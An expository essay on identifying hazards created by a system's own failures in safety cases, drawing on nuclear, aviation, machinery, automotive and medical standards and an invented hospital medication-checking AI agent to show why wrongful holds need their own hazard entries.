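# Identifying the hazards that an AI system's own failures create, in safety cases

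## Safety cases, hazards and failures

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The system can be a reactor, an aircraft, a braking computer or hospital software. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Carmakers, health services and the people responsible for high-rise buildings later adopted them too. Since 2024, researchers have been adapting them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available.

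According to *Safety cases*, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation wrote for its inspectors, the company that runs a British nuclear plant owns the plant's safety case and is legally responsible for it. The regulator expects the operators, maintainers and managers who will work from the case to help prepare it. *Safety Case Development*, by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, also lists customers, designers of neighbouring systems and victims as stakeholders. Stakeholders have different priorities; a customer weighs safety against cost and function, while a regulator cares mainly about safety.

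A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. One of ONR's sample claims is that reactor fuel retains its fission products in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. Evidence includes calculations, test results and operating records, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. In a small example from Wilson and colleagues, engineers argue that two parallel control channels are enough to make a system safe, so long as the channels fail independently. Their evidence is a calculation of how often the hardware fails and an analysis confirming that a single cause will not disable both channels. The argument can be hard to find in the paperwork. When Wilson and colleagues studied industrial safety cases, they always had to annotate the documents to find it.

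### Why the list of hazards matters

Nobody can directly test a claim as broad as "this system is acceptably safe", so a safety case breaks it down by hazard. For now, a hazard can mean a way people might come to harm. The case lists the hazards and, for each one, presents an argument and evidence that it has been removed or its risk reduced far enough. If every hazard on the list is under control, the case concludes that the system is acceptably safe.

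That last step needs the premise that nothing serious is missing from the list. Many engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a style of diagram in which claims at the top lead down to evidence at the bottom. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) in England publishes the rules in its *GSN Community Standard* (2021). In an SCSC template for software, the claim is that the software is acceptably safe to operate within a larger system, and the premise appears as an assumption: "All system hazards have been correctly identified". In this notation, an assumption is a statement that the argument uses without supporting it.

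Work elsewhere in a safety case, such as extra testing, cannot make up for a missing hazard. Each piece of evidence in the case supports a claim about a particular hazard. If a hazard is missing, there is no claim about it and nobody has to gather evidence for one, so a reviewer can check every branch of the diagram without finding a problem. Operating experience may eventually reveal the hazard, and ONR expects operators to take that experience into account when they review a case, normally at least every ten years, but an accident may happen before then.

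People can also neglect a hazard after listing it. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel reached a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers that the aircraft's safety case had "missed obvious risks". But according to the inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the fire hazard was on the list, as number H73. BAE Systems, which drew up the first two phases of the case, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. The Ministry of Defence team that finished the work then rated it tolerable.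 The Nimrod is therefore good evidence that people neglect hazards they have already written down, but weaker evidence about hazards that nobody thought of.

Haddon-Cave also reports a warning from Tim Kelly, who helped develop the notation. Some diagrams include the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refer the reader to the hazard log, the running record of hazards and how people have dealt with them. Kelly found that the real argument for mitigation can be much less tidy. The claim also covers only identified hazards, so it doesn't show how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

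### A medication agent

An invented example, in which both the agent and the events are fictional, is a language-model agent that checks medication orders in a hospital. Doctors enter the orders on a computer, and the agent reads each one together with the patient's record, including other drugs, allergies and recent blood tests. When it finds a dangerous combination, it flags the order to the doctor and the pharmacist. It can also put an order on hold, which prevents a nurse from giving the drug until a pharmacist releases the order. It cannot prescribe, change a dose or cancel an order.

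The hospital wants the agent because doctors sometimes prescribe drugs that are dangerous together, such as a blood thinner and a painkiller that makes bleeding worse. They would do this with or without the agent, so a dangerous prescription is a *standing hazard*, one that is present whether or not the system under study fails. Flagging and holding are the agent's *safety functions*, the things it does to reduce the risk from that hazard.

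If the agent misses a dangerous combination, this is a *loss failure*, which occurs when a system does not perform a function that somebody needs. The patient is roughly as well off as she would have been without the agent, unless the doctors and pharmacists have started checking less carefully because the agent is there.

Or suppose the agent puts a hold on a correctly prescribed antibiotic that a patient with sepsis needs within the hour. This is a *corrupt failure*, in which the system performs a function wrongly, at the wrong time or when nobody wants it. The hold stops a nurse from giving the drug, a danger that exists only because the agent acted. That makes it a *failure-induced hazard*, one that arises because the system under study fails.

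The terms do not correspond exactly. A warning that arrives after the nurse has given both drugs is a corrupt failure by this definition, because it came at the wrong time, but it has the same effect on the patient as no warning.

### Hazard, harm and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is a standard source for the more basic terms. The two international standards bodies wrote it for people who draft safety standards. It defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. A *hazardous situation* is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, and a *hazardous event* is an event that can cause harm.

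Hazards are easy to confuse with hazardous events. IADC's *Hazardous Event*, from the drilling industry's lexicon, gives examples of hazardous events that include a release of gas, a fire and a loss of buoyancy. Gas under pressure is the hazard, its escape is the hazardous event, and the resulting burns are the harm. In the hospital, the hazard is a hold on an urgently needed drug. The situation becomes hazardous when the held order is for a patient with sepsis. The hazardous event is the hour passing without a dose, and the harm is organ damage.

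*Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the wrongly held antibiotic, these are how many orders are urgent, how often the agent holds one of them, and how fast a pharmacist notices and releases it. A hospital could lower the risk by changing any of the three. For instance, it could leave the agent as it is and put a pharmacist on call all night.

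Safety, in the same vocabulary, is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk is the level society accepts in a given context. Some risk always remains. ISO/IEC use "safe" to mean protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm, and reject the everyday idea that it means protected from all hazards. What counts as safe therefore depends on which hazards someone has identified.

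### Fault, error and failure

Computer engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the usual reference for these terms. A *failure* is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error.

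Suppose a programmer makes a mistake in the link between the hospital laboratory and the agent, so that the link swaps two blood tests if they arrive in the same second. This mistake is the fault, and it may lie dormant for months. One night two results arrive together, and the agent's copy of one record now shows failing kidneys in a patient whose kidneys are fine. This wrong record is the error. Then a doctor orders an antibiotic for the patient, and the agent puts the order on hold because the dose is too high for failing kidneys. Only this last step is a failure. Many errors never have an effect outside the system. This one would have disappeared unnoticed if a fresh blood test had overwritten the bad result before the doctor placed the order, and a second, independent check of the record might also have stopped it.

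Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, and not only against its written specification. Suppose the hospital's specification tells the agent to hold every morphine order above a fixed dose, and the agent holds one for a dying patient whose doctor has deliberately raised the dose. The agent has met its specification but has still failed, because the specification is faulty. People may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and they may disagree about whether it was a failure.

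The same taxonomy classifies failures by what the user sees. A service can have the wrong content, or it can come too early or too late. When both content and timing are wrong, the service has either stopped (a halt, or silence if nothing comes out at all) or become erratic. Halts and silence most resemble the loss failure, and the rest are closer to the corrupt failure. Avižienis and colleagues also note that a mechanism for detecting failures can itself fail, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure. The medication agent is in effect a detector for prescribing mistakes, so it can fail in both ways. A missed mistake is harder to notice than a false alarm, because an order that the agent wrongly passed looks exactly like one that was fine. A hold is visible at once, even if it takes a pharmacist some time to see that it is a mistake.

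### What should go on the list?

The hospital's safety case for the agent needs a list of hazards, and there are two views of what belongs on it. The narrower view is that the list should include only standing hazards. The agent is there to reduce the harm from dangerous prescriptions, so the hospital lists dangerous prescriptions and argues that the agent catches enough of them. The wider view is that the list should also include the hazards that the agent's own failures create, so the wrongful hold gets its own entry, with a claim and evidence.

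The definition of a hazard is too wide to settle the matter. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, also defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm" and notes that this is a wide definition. It covers both a dangerous prescription and a wrongful hold. ISO/IEC Guide 51 does contain a hint, because it asks for care that a measure chosen to reduce one risk does not result in another intolerable risk, and the agent is such a measure.

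A hazard list can also consist entirely of the system's own failures, as in the safety case that Wilson and colleagues work through for an experimental computer-aided braking system in a car. Their analysis identifies seven hazards, including a complete lack of braking, brakes that come on or release unexpectedly, wheels that lock, and too long a delay between the driver's demand and the braking. They rate the first two as catastrophic. The case also mentions the danger that the system was meant to reduce, which is that drivers react too slowly for higher speed limits, but it treats this as a reason for building the system and not as a hazard.

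The hospital's choice of list determines what it tests. Suppose it lists only standing hazards and tests the agent on 10,000 old orders, each containing a dangerous combination, and the agent puts 9,900 of them on hold. The hospital now has strong evidence about how often the agent misses dangerous combinations. It has no evidence about how often the agent wrongly holds safe orders, because the test included none, and an agent that held every order would have got a perfect score.

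## Hazards that exist anyway and hazards the system adds

European air traffic control once had the opposite problem to the hospital's. Its engineers studied how their equipment could fail but paid little attention to how much danger it removed when it worked. To correct this, they separated the hazards that exist anyway from the hazards that a system adds, and based an assessment method on this distinction.

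Early safety work for SESAR, a research programme to modernise European air traffic management, concluded that the system would need 1.7 times its existing capacity by 2020. It also concluded that the risk per flight of most types of accident would have to fall by a factor of three, roughly the square of the traffic increase. Fowler, Perrin and Pierce explain in *2020 Foresight*, an article on the reasoning behind SESAR's method, that more reliable versions of the existing equipment would not achieve this. Controllers would need equipment with new functions, and someone had to work out how much safer those functions would make flying.

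The existing method did not suit that job well. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates air traffic control in Europe, had adapted it from the aircraft industry, which uses two standards together. ARP 4754 covers what an aircraft's systems must do, and ARP 4761 covers how they might fail. EUROCONTROL borrowed mainly from ARP 4761 and had no equivalent of ARP 4754. According to Fowler and colleagues, the method worked well enough for years because the equipment mostly supplied information to human controllers, who did the rest of the work. It stopped working as machines took over more of the controllers' job.

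### The success approach and the failure approach

Fowler and colleagues explain the distinction with a nuclear power station and a car airbag. From a safety point of view, they don't mind whether the station supplies electricity. They mind what it might do to its surroundings if something inside it fails, such as leaking radiation. (A hospital on the same grid might mind about the electricity too, so this is a simplification.)

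People fit airbags to deal with a danger that already exists. A head-on collision can kill the people in the front seats of any car, so it is a standing hazard, which air traffic control calls a pre-existing hazard. But an airbag can also inflate without a collision and injure the driver, which is a system-generated hazard.

Suppose an analyst looks only at the airbag's failures. It might not inflate in a collision, or it might inflate without one. The analyst can set a limit on how often each may happen, but doesn't learn whether an inflated airbag protects anybody. In this analysis, the only effect of fitting an airbag is that it occasionally hurts people, so the logical conclusion is to leave it out.

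Fowler and colleagues therefore call for two assessments. The *success approach* assesses how far the system reduces the pre-existing risk when it works. For an airbag, this depends on factors such as its shape, its position and how fast it inflates. The *failure approach* assesses how much risk the system creates when it fails or when people misuse it. According to EUROCONTROL's summary, this second assessment has to show that the system is still acceptably safe once infrequent failures are taken into account. The success approach comes first because people have to define what the system should do before they can define what counts as a failure.

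### Negating the objectives

*2020 Foresight* goes through the steps for terminal areas, the busy airspace around airports. Analysts begin by describing the airspace, including its routes, traffic, terrain and weather. Then they list the pre-existing hazards:

- aircraft on courses that would lead to a mid-air collision
- flight towards the ground or an obstacle
- entry into restricted airspace
- an encounter with another aircraft's wake
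- an encounter with bad weather

They link these hazards to the services that air traffic control provides, such as keeping arriving aircraft apart. They then write objectives, based on those services, for what the system must do in both ordinary and rare conditions.

To find the system-generated hazards, they ask what would happen if the system failed to achieve each objective. They limit how often each failure may occur, and any way they find to make its consequences less severe becomes a further objective.

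SESAR's 2019 assessment of helicopter approaches followed this pattern. It began with four pre-existing hazards and derived three system-generated ones by negating its safety objectives. All three are loss failures. The method makes corrupt failures easy to miss, though helicopter approaches may have no serious ones.

Many objectives have the form "when C happens, do A". Negating such an objective gives the case where C happens and the system does not do A, but leaves out the case where the system does A although C has not happened. For example, one of the hospital's objectives might be that the agent holds every order containing a dangerous combination. Its negation is that a dangerous order goes through, which does not cover the agent wrongly holding the antibiotic.

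Negation does find corrupt failures when the objectives include prohibitions. In *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, Fowler (2022) includes a requirement that the lights at a pedestrian crossing must never signal pedestrians and vehicles to go at the same time. Its negation is two green lights at once, a corrupt failure that could easily kill someone. But whoever wrote the requirement had already thought of that hazard, so negating the requirement doesn't identify a new one.

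SESAR JU's *SESAR Solution 53B SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3*, a later assessment, contains objectives of both kinds. It covers software that predicts the paths of aircraft and warns controllers about conflicts. The two pre-existing hazards it lists, which it calls "hazards inherent to aviation", are severe weather and aircraft whose intended paths conflict. One requirement is that the software points out pairs of aircraft that will conflict as they enter or leave a controller's sector. Negating this requirement gives a missed pair, not a false alarm. But one of the assessment's overall criteria is that controllers must not create more conflicts through poor attempts to resolve others, even as traffic grows. Negating that criterion gives a hazard that air traffic control has added.

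Fowler and colleagues call negation only "a good starting point". EUROCONTROL's guidance, *Identification of Failure Modes, External Events and Hazards*, lists prompts for analysts to apply to each function. They include total and partial loss, as well as "too early", "too late", "inadvertent operation", data sent to the wrong place, and undetected data corruption. Applying "inadvertent operation" to the agent's hold would lead analysts to consider the antibiotic. The guidance's template for naming a hazard combines a failure mode, a function, a length of time and a setting. The hospital's entry could be "inadvertent operation of the hold for more than one hour on a ward that treats sepsis". Applying every prompt to every function takes a long time, and the guidance allows analysts to shorten the list if necessary. If they drop "inadvertent operation" to save time, they will again find mostly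 losses.

*Identification of critical scenarios of risk* (Mehadhebi, 2015) describes a chart that French air traffic control safety staff used while developing 4-Flight, a large replacement of controllers' equipment. The chart listed scenarios in which controllers make a dangerous mistake, such as failing to notice that an incoming flight conflicts with another. For each scenario, the staff recorded whether they expected each new tool to make the mistake less likely, feared that it would make the mistake more likely, or expected no effect. They later added a category for tools that could increase the risk if controllers used them improperly, and filled it in during sessions in which operational experts were designing the tools.

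This prevents a tool's benefits from hiding its dangers, since the same scenario can carry both marks. The method's weakness is that the scenarios came from past incidents. Mehadhebi argues that the underlying human errors are general enough to apply to the new equipment too. That is plausible for an error like overlooking a conflict, but it is less clear that a kind of accident that only the new equipment makes possible could be identified from past incidents.

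### Three roles in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, a widely used international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, came out of process industries such as chemical manufacturing. It offers a more exact way to separate the two kinds of hazard. Fowler reads it as requiring an analysis to assign three roles.

The *equipment under control* is whatever is dangerous to begin with. Fowler argues that the standard's definition is broad enough to include a flow of traffic, not just a machine. The *control system* makes the equipment operate as people want. A *safety function* keeps the equipment in a safe state, or returns it to one, with respect to a particular hazardous event. A *safety-related system* is one that carries out safety functions.

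In the pedestrian example, the equipment under control is the road traffic, because vehicles endanger pedestrians and not the reverse. The control system consists mainly of drivers, who generally obey signs and try not to hit people. This may be safe enough on a quiet road, but on a busy one the town needs a safety function that keeps pedestrians and moving vehicles apart. Fowler deliberately leaves the method open at this stage. Traffic lights would separate the two in time, and a footbridge would separate them in space.

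In this scheme, the first list of hazards is made before anyone designs a crossing, and it covers the traffic and its drivers. The main hazard is that vehicles and pedestrians are about to occupy the same piece of road. Fowler adds a driver who fails to avoid a stray pedestrian, because the standard requires this list to include fault conditions too. Failures of the crossing lights are considered later, once the lights have been designed.

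Whether a failure belongs to the original danger or the added danger depends on the role of what fails. A driver's mistake is part of the original danger, which the crossing is there to reduce, while a fault in the lights is a danger the crossing adds. At the hospital, the equipment under control could be the flow of drugs to patients, with doctors, pharmacists and nurses as the control system and the agent performing a safety function. If the hospital later allowed the agent to write prescriptions, the agent would become part of the control system, and its prescribing mistakes would count as part of the original danger, like the doctors' mistakes. The same choice of role arises with frontier models.

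A control system can also count as a safety-related system if it contributes enough to safety. IEC 61508 requires analysts to treat it as one if they claim that one of its functions fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours.

### Adding up the risk

Fowler uses these roles to derive an equation for how much a safety function helps. It starts with the risk from the equipment and its control system when there is no safety function. If a safety function is added and never fails, the risk falls by the largest amount that this design can achieve, the *maximum risk reduction*. Some risk normally remains, because even a function that works perfectly cannot deal with every situation.

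Real safety functions do fail. Fowler does not count a loss failure as a new risk, because the danger was there before and the function has merely failed to remove it. A corrupt failure is a new source of risk, because the function itself does the damage. Both reduce the benefit:

actual risk reduction = maximum risk reduction − risk from corrupt failures − risk from loss failures

The remaining risk is the original risk minus the actual reduction. Fowler takes this equation from a diagram that is not in IEC 61508, though he argues that it follows from the standard's principles.

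In *2020 Foresight*, Fowler and his co-authors use "system-generated" slightly more broadly, to cover all the risk from an airbag's failures, including its failure to inflate. This wider usage explains how an assessment can list three "system-generated" hazards that are all losses of function. Readers of such a list need to check whether it includes any new hazards or only existing ones that return when the system fails.

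Suppose drug combinations would cause 100 harmful events a year at the hospital without the agent. An agent that never failed would prevent 90 of them. The other ten might involve drugs that patients bought themselves and never mentioned. Loss failures allow five of the 90 to happen, and wrongful holds cause eight new harmful events.

| | Harmful events a year |
|---|---:|
| Without the agent | 100 |
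| Prevented by an agent that never fails | −90 |
| Let through by loss failures | +5 |
| Caused by corrupt failures | +8 |
| Remaining | 23 |

The actual reduction is 90 − 8 − 5 = 77, which leaves 23 harmful events. A hospital that listed only dangerous prescriptions would count the ten events that the agent could never have prevented and the five that it missed. It would report 15 events and overlook the other eight, which are more than a third of the total.

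The calculation treats all harmful events as equally serious, so a real calculation would have to weight them by severity. It also assumes that the 100 stays the same after the agent is introduced, which would be wrong if doctors began to rely on the agent.

Fowler also presents the sum as a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Harm results if either the original hazard occurs and the safety function is ineffective or does not act, or the function acts corruptly and nobody corrects it in time. To estimate the eight harmful events in the second branch, the hospital would need to know how often the agent wrongly holds an urgent order and how often no pharmacist releases the drug before the patient is harmed. If the agent wrongly holds 80 urgent orders a year and one in ten is not released in time, eight harmful events result.

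### How often may each hazard happen?

Once the hospital has decided how much harm it can tolerate, it can use the same arithmetic to work out how often the agent may fail. If the limit is 25 harmful events a year and 10 would happen even if the agent never failed, its failures must cause no more than 15 a year.

The hospital then has to divide the 15 among the different hazards. According to Fowler, the schemes that engineers use for this spread the target evenly over all the causes of failure. Not every occurrence of a hazard leads to harm, so the limit also depends on how often it does:

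tolerable frequency of a hazard = tolerable harm from all failures ÷ (number of hazards × probability that the hazard causes harm)

Suppose the hospital lists three hazards: a missed combination, a wrongful hold, and a warning that goes to the wrong doctor. It allows each hazard to cause up to five harmful events a year. If one wrongful hold in ten causes harm, the agent can make up to 50 wrongful holds a year.

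The agent in the example makes 80 wrongful holds, which exceeds the limit for that hazard. Yet if misdirected warnings cause no harm, the total of 23 is still within the hospital's limit of 25. The even split causes this odd result. Fowler calls such divisions somewhat arbitrary and wants engineers to review them when they know more about the physical design. The formula also depends on a complete list of hazards. If the hospital left out wrongful holds, it would divide the 15 between the other two hazards, allowing each 7.5 harmful events, and would set no limit on wrongful holds.

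Fowler and colleagues' more basic complaint is that many traditional schemes ignore the harm that remains when the system works perfectly. Using such a scheme, the hospital would allow failures to cause all 25 harmful events, making 35 in total with the ten that the agent cannot prevent. The first SESAR assessment therefore used an approach based on EUROCONTROL's Integrated Risk Picture instead of a traditional scheme. The Integrated Risk Picture is a model of accidents that includes what air traffic control prevents as well as what it causes.

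IEC 61508 can blur the difference between the kinds of failure. Early in a project, engineers set a target for how often a safety function may fail. Fowler suggests one number for ineffectiveness, loss and corrupt behaviour together, because separate estimates would need design details that nobody has yet. For rarely needed functions, the standard expresses the target as a probability of failure each time the function is needed. That suits a missed dangerous prescription, but a wrongful hold happens to a patient who did not need the function. More safe orders mean more chances of a wrongful hold, even if the number of dangerous orders stays the same. Later, Fowler has the engineers identify the system's individual failure modes and limit each one, so the wrongful hold can then have its own number.

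### Why neither approach is enough alone

Fowler's main conclusion is that an analysis of failures cannot show by itself that a system is tolerably safe. A second medication agent might fail exactly as often as the first, letting through five harmful events a year and causing eight, but recognise far fewer dangerous combinations. If it would prevent only ten harmful events a year without any failures, the hospital would have 100 − 10 + 5 + 8 = 103 harmful events a year, three more than with no agent. An analysis of failures gives 13 harmful events a year for both agents, although the first prevents most of the harm and the second increases it.

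For the better agent, small changes in how well it works also matter more than small changes in how often it fails. Reducing its maximum benefit by a tenth adds nine harmful events a year, while reducing its failures by a tenth prevents 1.3. Fowler and colleagues make the same point about airbags.

Mehadhebi describes a similar case at Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam, which was considering different runway and taxiway crossings, together with a system to warn controllers when something entered a runway in use. Dutch researchers simulated the people and equipment involved and found that the warning tended to come after the pilot had already seen the intruder and reacted, so the system helped less than people thought even when it worked. Asking controllers would have given a misleading picture, because they might still have believed that they had played a key part in resolving the conflict. Much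 depended on the pilot seeing the intruder, and Schiphol often has poor visibility. A conventional hazard assessment had judged the danger acceptable, but the simulation led to the opposite conclusion.

Fowler finds the same mistake in claims about self-driving cars. In 2021 the British transport secretary, Grant Shapps, announced a first step towards self-driving cars on British roads, and supported it with the figure that 85% of road accidents involve some human error. Britain had 1,752 reported road deaths in the year to June 2019, and Fowler estimates that human error played a part in about 1,450 of them. A more reliable driver might save many of those lives, but it would also have to prevent the accidents that human drivers already prevent, for example by braking for a child or noticing a car drifting out of its lane. There are far more of these, and the 85% figure leaves them out. If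 a self-driving car is worse at preventing them than people are, deaths could rise even though it never gets tired or drunk.

Fowler has made this case for years, including in *Functional Safety by Design* (Fowler, 2015), which uses two transport examples to argue that following an industry's own process standards leads to an incomplete solution. He also led the writing of *2020 Foresight*, so the agreement between SESAR's method and his reading of IEC 61508 is not independent support. His description of how badly the rail and air traffic industries went wrong is one consultant's view, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on who did it.

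An analysis of success alone also cannot show that a system is safe, and this matters more for the hospital's narrow list. The agent prevents 85 of the 90 preventable harmful events each year, not counting the harm it causes. If its wrongful holds harmed 85 other patients, the hospital would be no better off than without it, and if they harmed more than 85, the agent would do more harm than good.

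The hospital therefore needs several kinds of evidence. It can estimate the original 100 from records made before it used the agent. A test on dangerous orders, like the one with 10,000 old prescriptions, shows how many the agent catches, and engineers can sort the misses into combinations it could never recognise and occasions when it failed. To estimate the eight, the hospital has to run the agent on ordinary, correct orders, including urgent ones, and time how long a pharmacist takes to release each wrongful hold.

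## What standards and guidance require analysts to look for

The hospital's engineers may gather this evidence because they think it wise or because a rule requires it. Several industries have standards with such rules. Each standard has a clause on hazard identification that lists the conditions analysts must consider, such as normal operation, breakdown and misuse. Most of these clauses would lead the hospital to identify wrongful holds as a hazard, some more directly than others.

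### Machinery

ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), is the general safety standard for machines. It defines a hazard as Guide 51 does. A note to the definition distinguishes hazards that are permanently present while people use the machine as intended, such as moving parts, noise and heat, from those that can appear unexpectedly, such as an explosion or a part that breaks and flies off.

This division resembles the one between standing and failure-induced hazards, but the two don't match exactly. A saw blade is a standing hazard because it is dangerous whether or not the saw fails, but it is only in the workshop because the saw is. Bad weather, one of air traffic control's pre-existing hazards, would be there without any equipment. Unexpected hazards don't always involve a failure either. ISO's examples include a fall caused by acceleration or deceleration, which can happen to someone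 riding on a machine that is working properly.

A draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the note and requires designers to identify reasonably foreseeable hazards of both kinds, from the machine's transport and installation to its scrapping. Listing only the blade, the noise and the heat would not meet this requirement. Designers must consider the tasks people perform on the machine, the ways operators might misuse it or lose control of it, and both of its possible states, performing its intended function and malfunctioning. The draft gives eight reasons for a malfunction, including a failed component, a software error, a disturbed power supply and a damaged floor.

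One of the eight reasons, "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence", is new. It covers a model that keeps learning in use and drifts from what its designers intended. Many models don't change after training, so a mistake by one of them would have to count as a design error or deficiency, which is another of the eight reasons.

The draft defines a malfunction as a failure to perform an intended function, which sounds like a loss failure. A press that closes on its own has instead performed a function that nobody asked for. Such corrupt failures are in scope, because ISO's examples of unexpected hazards include crushing after an unintended start-up, but a designer learns this only from the examples.

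The draft also covers people's reactions to a malfunction. Its list of tasks includes clearing jams and looking for faults, and its list of operator behaviour includes reflexes. For example, if a workpiece slips and the operator grabs at it, a blade that is working normally may cut her hand. The blade was already listed as a permanent hazard, but she reached towards it because of the malfunction.

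The draft is less convincing on hackers. According to ISO, a cybersecurity breach introduces no new hazards but can set off hazardous events. That is true if the hazard is the crushing force of the press, which is the same whoever starts it, but then a faulty switch would introduce no new hazard either. In the note to the definition, however, crushing after an unintended start-up is a hazard in its own right. The hospital could likewise list "a patient gets an urgent drug too late" as one hazard, with the wrongful hold among its causes, or give the wrongful hold its own entry. Either works if someone then traces the causes, so the number of entries on a list is a poor measure of how much it covers.

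### Medical devices and industrial control

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify known and foreseeable hazards associated with the device in both normal and fault conditions, and to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. If the medication agent counted as a medical device, its manufacturer would have to list the wrongful hold and the missed warning, while doctors' dangerous prescriptions would mainly be the reason for making the device. Engineers could disagree about whether it is a fault when a language model misreads a patient's notes although nothing in it has broken, but because the standard covers both conditions, they have to look for the hazard either way.

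As Fowler explains, the equivalent clause in IEC 61508 requires analysts to determine the hazards of the equipment under control and its control system in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including fault conditions, foreseeable misuse, and malevolent or unauthorised action. They must also include human factors and pay particular attention to unusual or infrequent ways of operating the equipment. They then work out what leads to each hazard, and either the size of its risk or its consequences.

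This first list doesn't include every failure, despite the words "fault conditions", because nobody has chosen the safety functions yet. Analysts can add the agent's wrongful holds only once engineers have specified the agent.

Engineers also set the limits of the analysis beforehand, and they can set them too narrowly. For the pedestrian crossing, Fowler suggests that they might leave out collisions between vehicles. But if a fault turns the lights red without warning, a driver may brake hard and the car behind may hit hers. The crossing has added this hazard, and the chosen limits exclude it. The standard partly allows for this problem because it calls for engineers to go back and forth between setting the limits and analysing the hazards.

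### UK defence

The widest wording is in ASEMS Online's *Functional Safety Analysis*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, which describes a method for identifying the hazards of correct operation, incorrect operation and non-operation. A ship's radar can create all three kinds of hazard. When it works correctly, its radiation may injure someone standing too close to the antenna. If a safety interlock breaks, the radar may transmit when the crew expect it to be off, which is the guidance's own example of incorrect operation. If the radar stops working, the crew may not notice another ship.

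The guidance also separates degraded performance, human error and bad timing, so a warning that arrives after the nurse has given both drugs clearly counts as bad timing. It applies the questions to warning functions and to functions that protect against other hazards, so it directly covers failures of safety functions, which the IEC 61508 clause does not. It also includes indirect effects, such as electromagnetic interference from a failed component disturbing the equipment next to it.

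The method depends on a complete description of what the system does. If the description omits a minor or non-obvious function, analysts may miss its hazards. This is a particular problem for an agent built on a general-purpose model, which can do many things that nobody has listed as functions. The guidance also warns that the method is poor at finding hazards that come from components or from where they are installed, so engineers have to combine it with other methods. One of the guidance's sources is the aircraft standard ARP 4761, whose functional hazard assessment uses similar questions.

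### Cars

The hazards covered by ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, are almost the reverse of those on the hospital's narrow list. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, so its hazards are things that a vehicle's electronics do wrong. Brakes that come on by themselves are a hazard in this sense, but a child running into the road is not. The experimental braking system that Wilson and colleagues analysed had a hazard list of this type.

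The definition left some hazards uncovered once cars began to interpret their surroundings. For example, an emergency braking system might mistake the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle and stop the car on a motorway. ISO 26262 applies if a damaged memory chip corrupted the camera image. But if every part worked as designed and the design was not good enough at telling shadows from obstacles, the standard does not apply because nothing malfunctioned, even though the driver behind faces the same danger.

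ISO therefore added ISO 21448, published as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. It covers hazards from *functional insufficiencies*, which are shortfalls in what a system was designed or trained to do, with no part broken. It also covers foreseeable misuse, but not faults, which ISO 26262 covers.

This distinction matters for AI because a trained model can make serious mistakes while running as its developers built it. If the hospital searched only for malfunctions in the narrow sense, it might find the link that swaps two blood tests but miss an agent that withholds an antibiotic because it misread a doctor's note.

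The clauses compare as follows.

| Field | Text | Normal working | Failure | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | ISO 12100 | Yes | Yes | Foreseeable misuse |
| Medical devices | ISO 14971 | Yes | Yes | Foreseeable misuse |
| Industrial control | IEC 61508, first hazard analysis | Yes | Yes, for the equipment and its control system | Foreseeable misuse and malevolent action |
| UK defence | Functional Safety Analysis | Yes | Yes, including safety functions | Human error |
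| Cars | ISO 26262 | No | Yes | Only together with a malfunction |
| Cars | ISO 21448 | Yes, including functional insufficiencies | No | Foreseeable misuse |

### York's guidance for AI

Researchers at the University of York have adapted this practice to AI in three linked documents. AMLAS covers a single machine-learning component, and SACE covers the autonomous system that contains it. The BIG argument combines the two and adds ethical questions and general-purpose models.

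*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages for building a component's safety case, none of which identifies the system's hazards. AMLAS starts from safety requirements that the engineers of the whole system have already derived. Those engineers must state concretely which failures in the component's output could contribute to a hazard. The component's safety case then includes the assumption that the requirements are correct. If the system's engineers never thought of wrongful holds, the component's safety case can be flawless and still contain no evidence about them.

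The last stage of AMLAS examines the component's mistakes. Developers predict its erroneous outputs and the erroneous inputs it might receive from noisy sensors or attackers, then record both in a log. The surrounding system has to remain acceptably safe when these errors occur. For example, a pedestrian detector may fail to detect someone for a few frames because an object is in the way. The car can ignore a gap that short because people don't suddenly vanish.

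AMLAS also covers errors in both directions. For a cancer screening tool, it suggests requirements for both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. It mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before deployment, so it suits a screening tool better than a language-model agent.

#### Scenarios and failures in SACE

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) includes hazard identification. The current version describes eight stages and covers hazardous scenarios in Stage 2 and hazardous failures in Stage 6.

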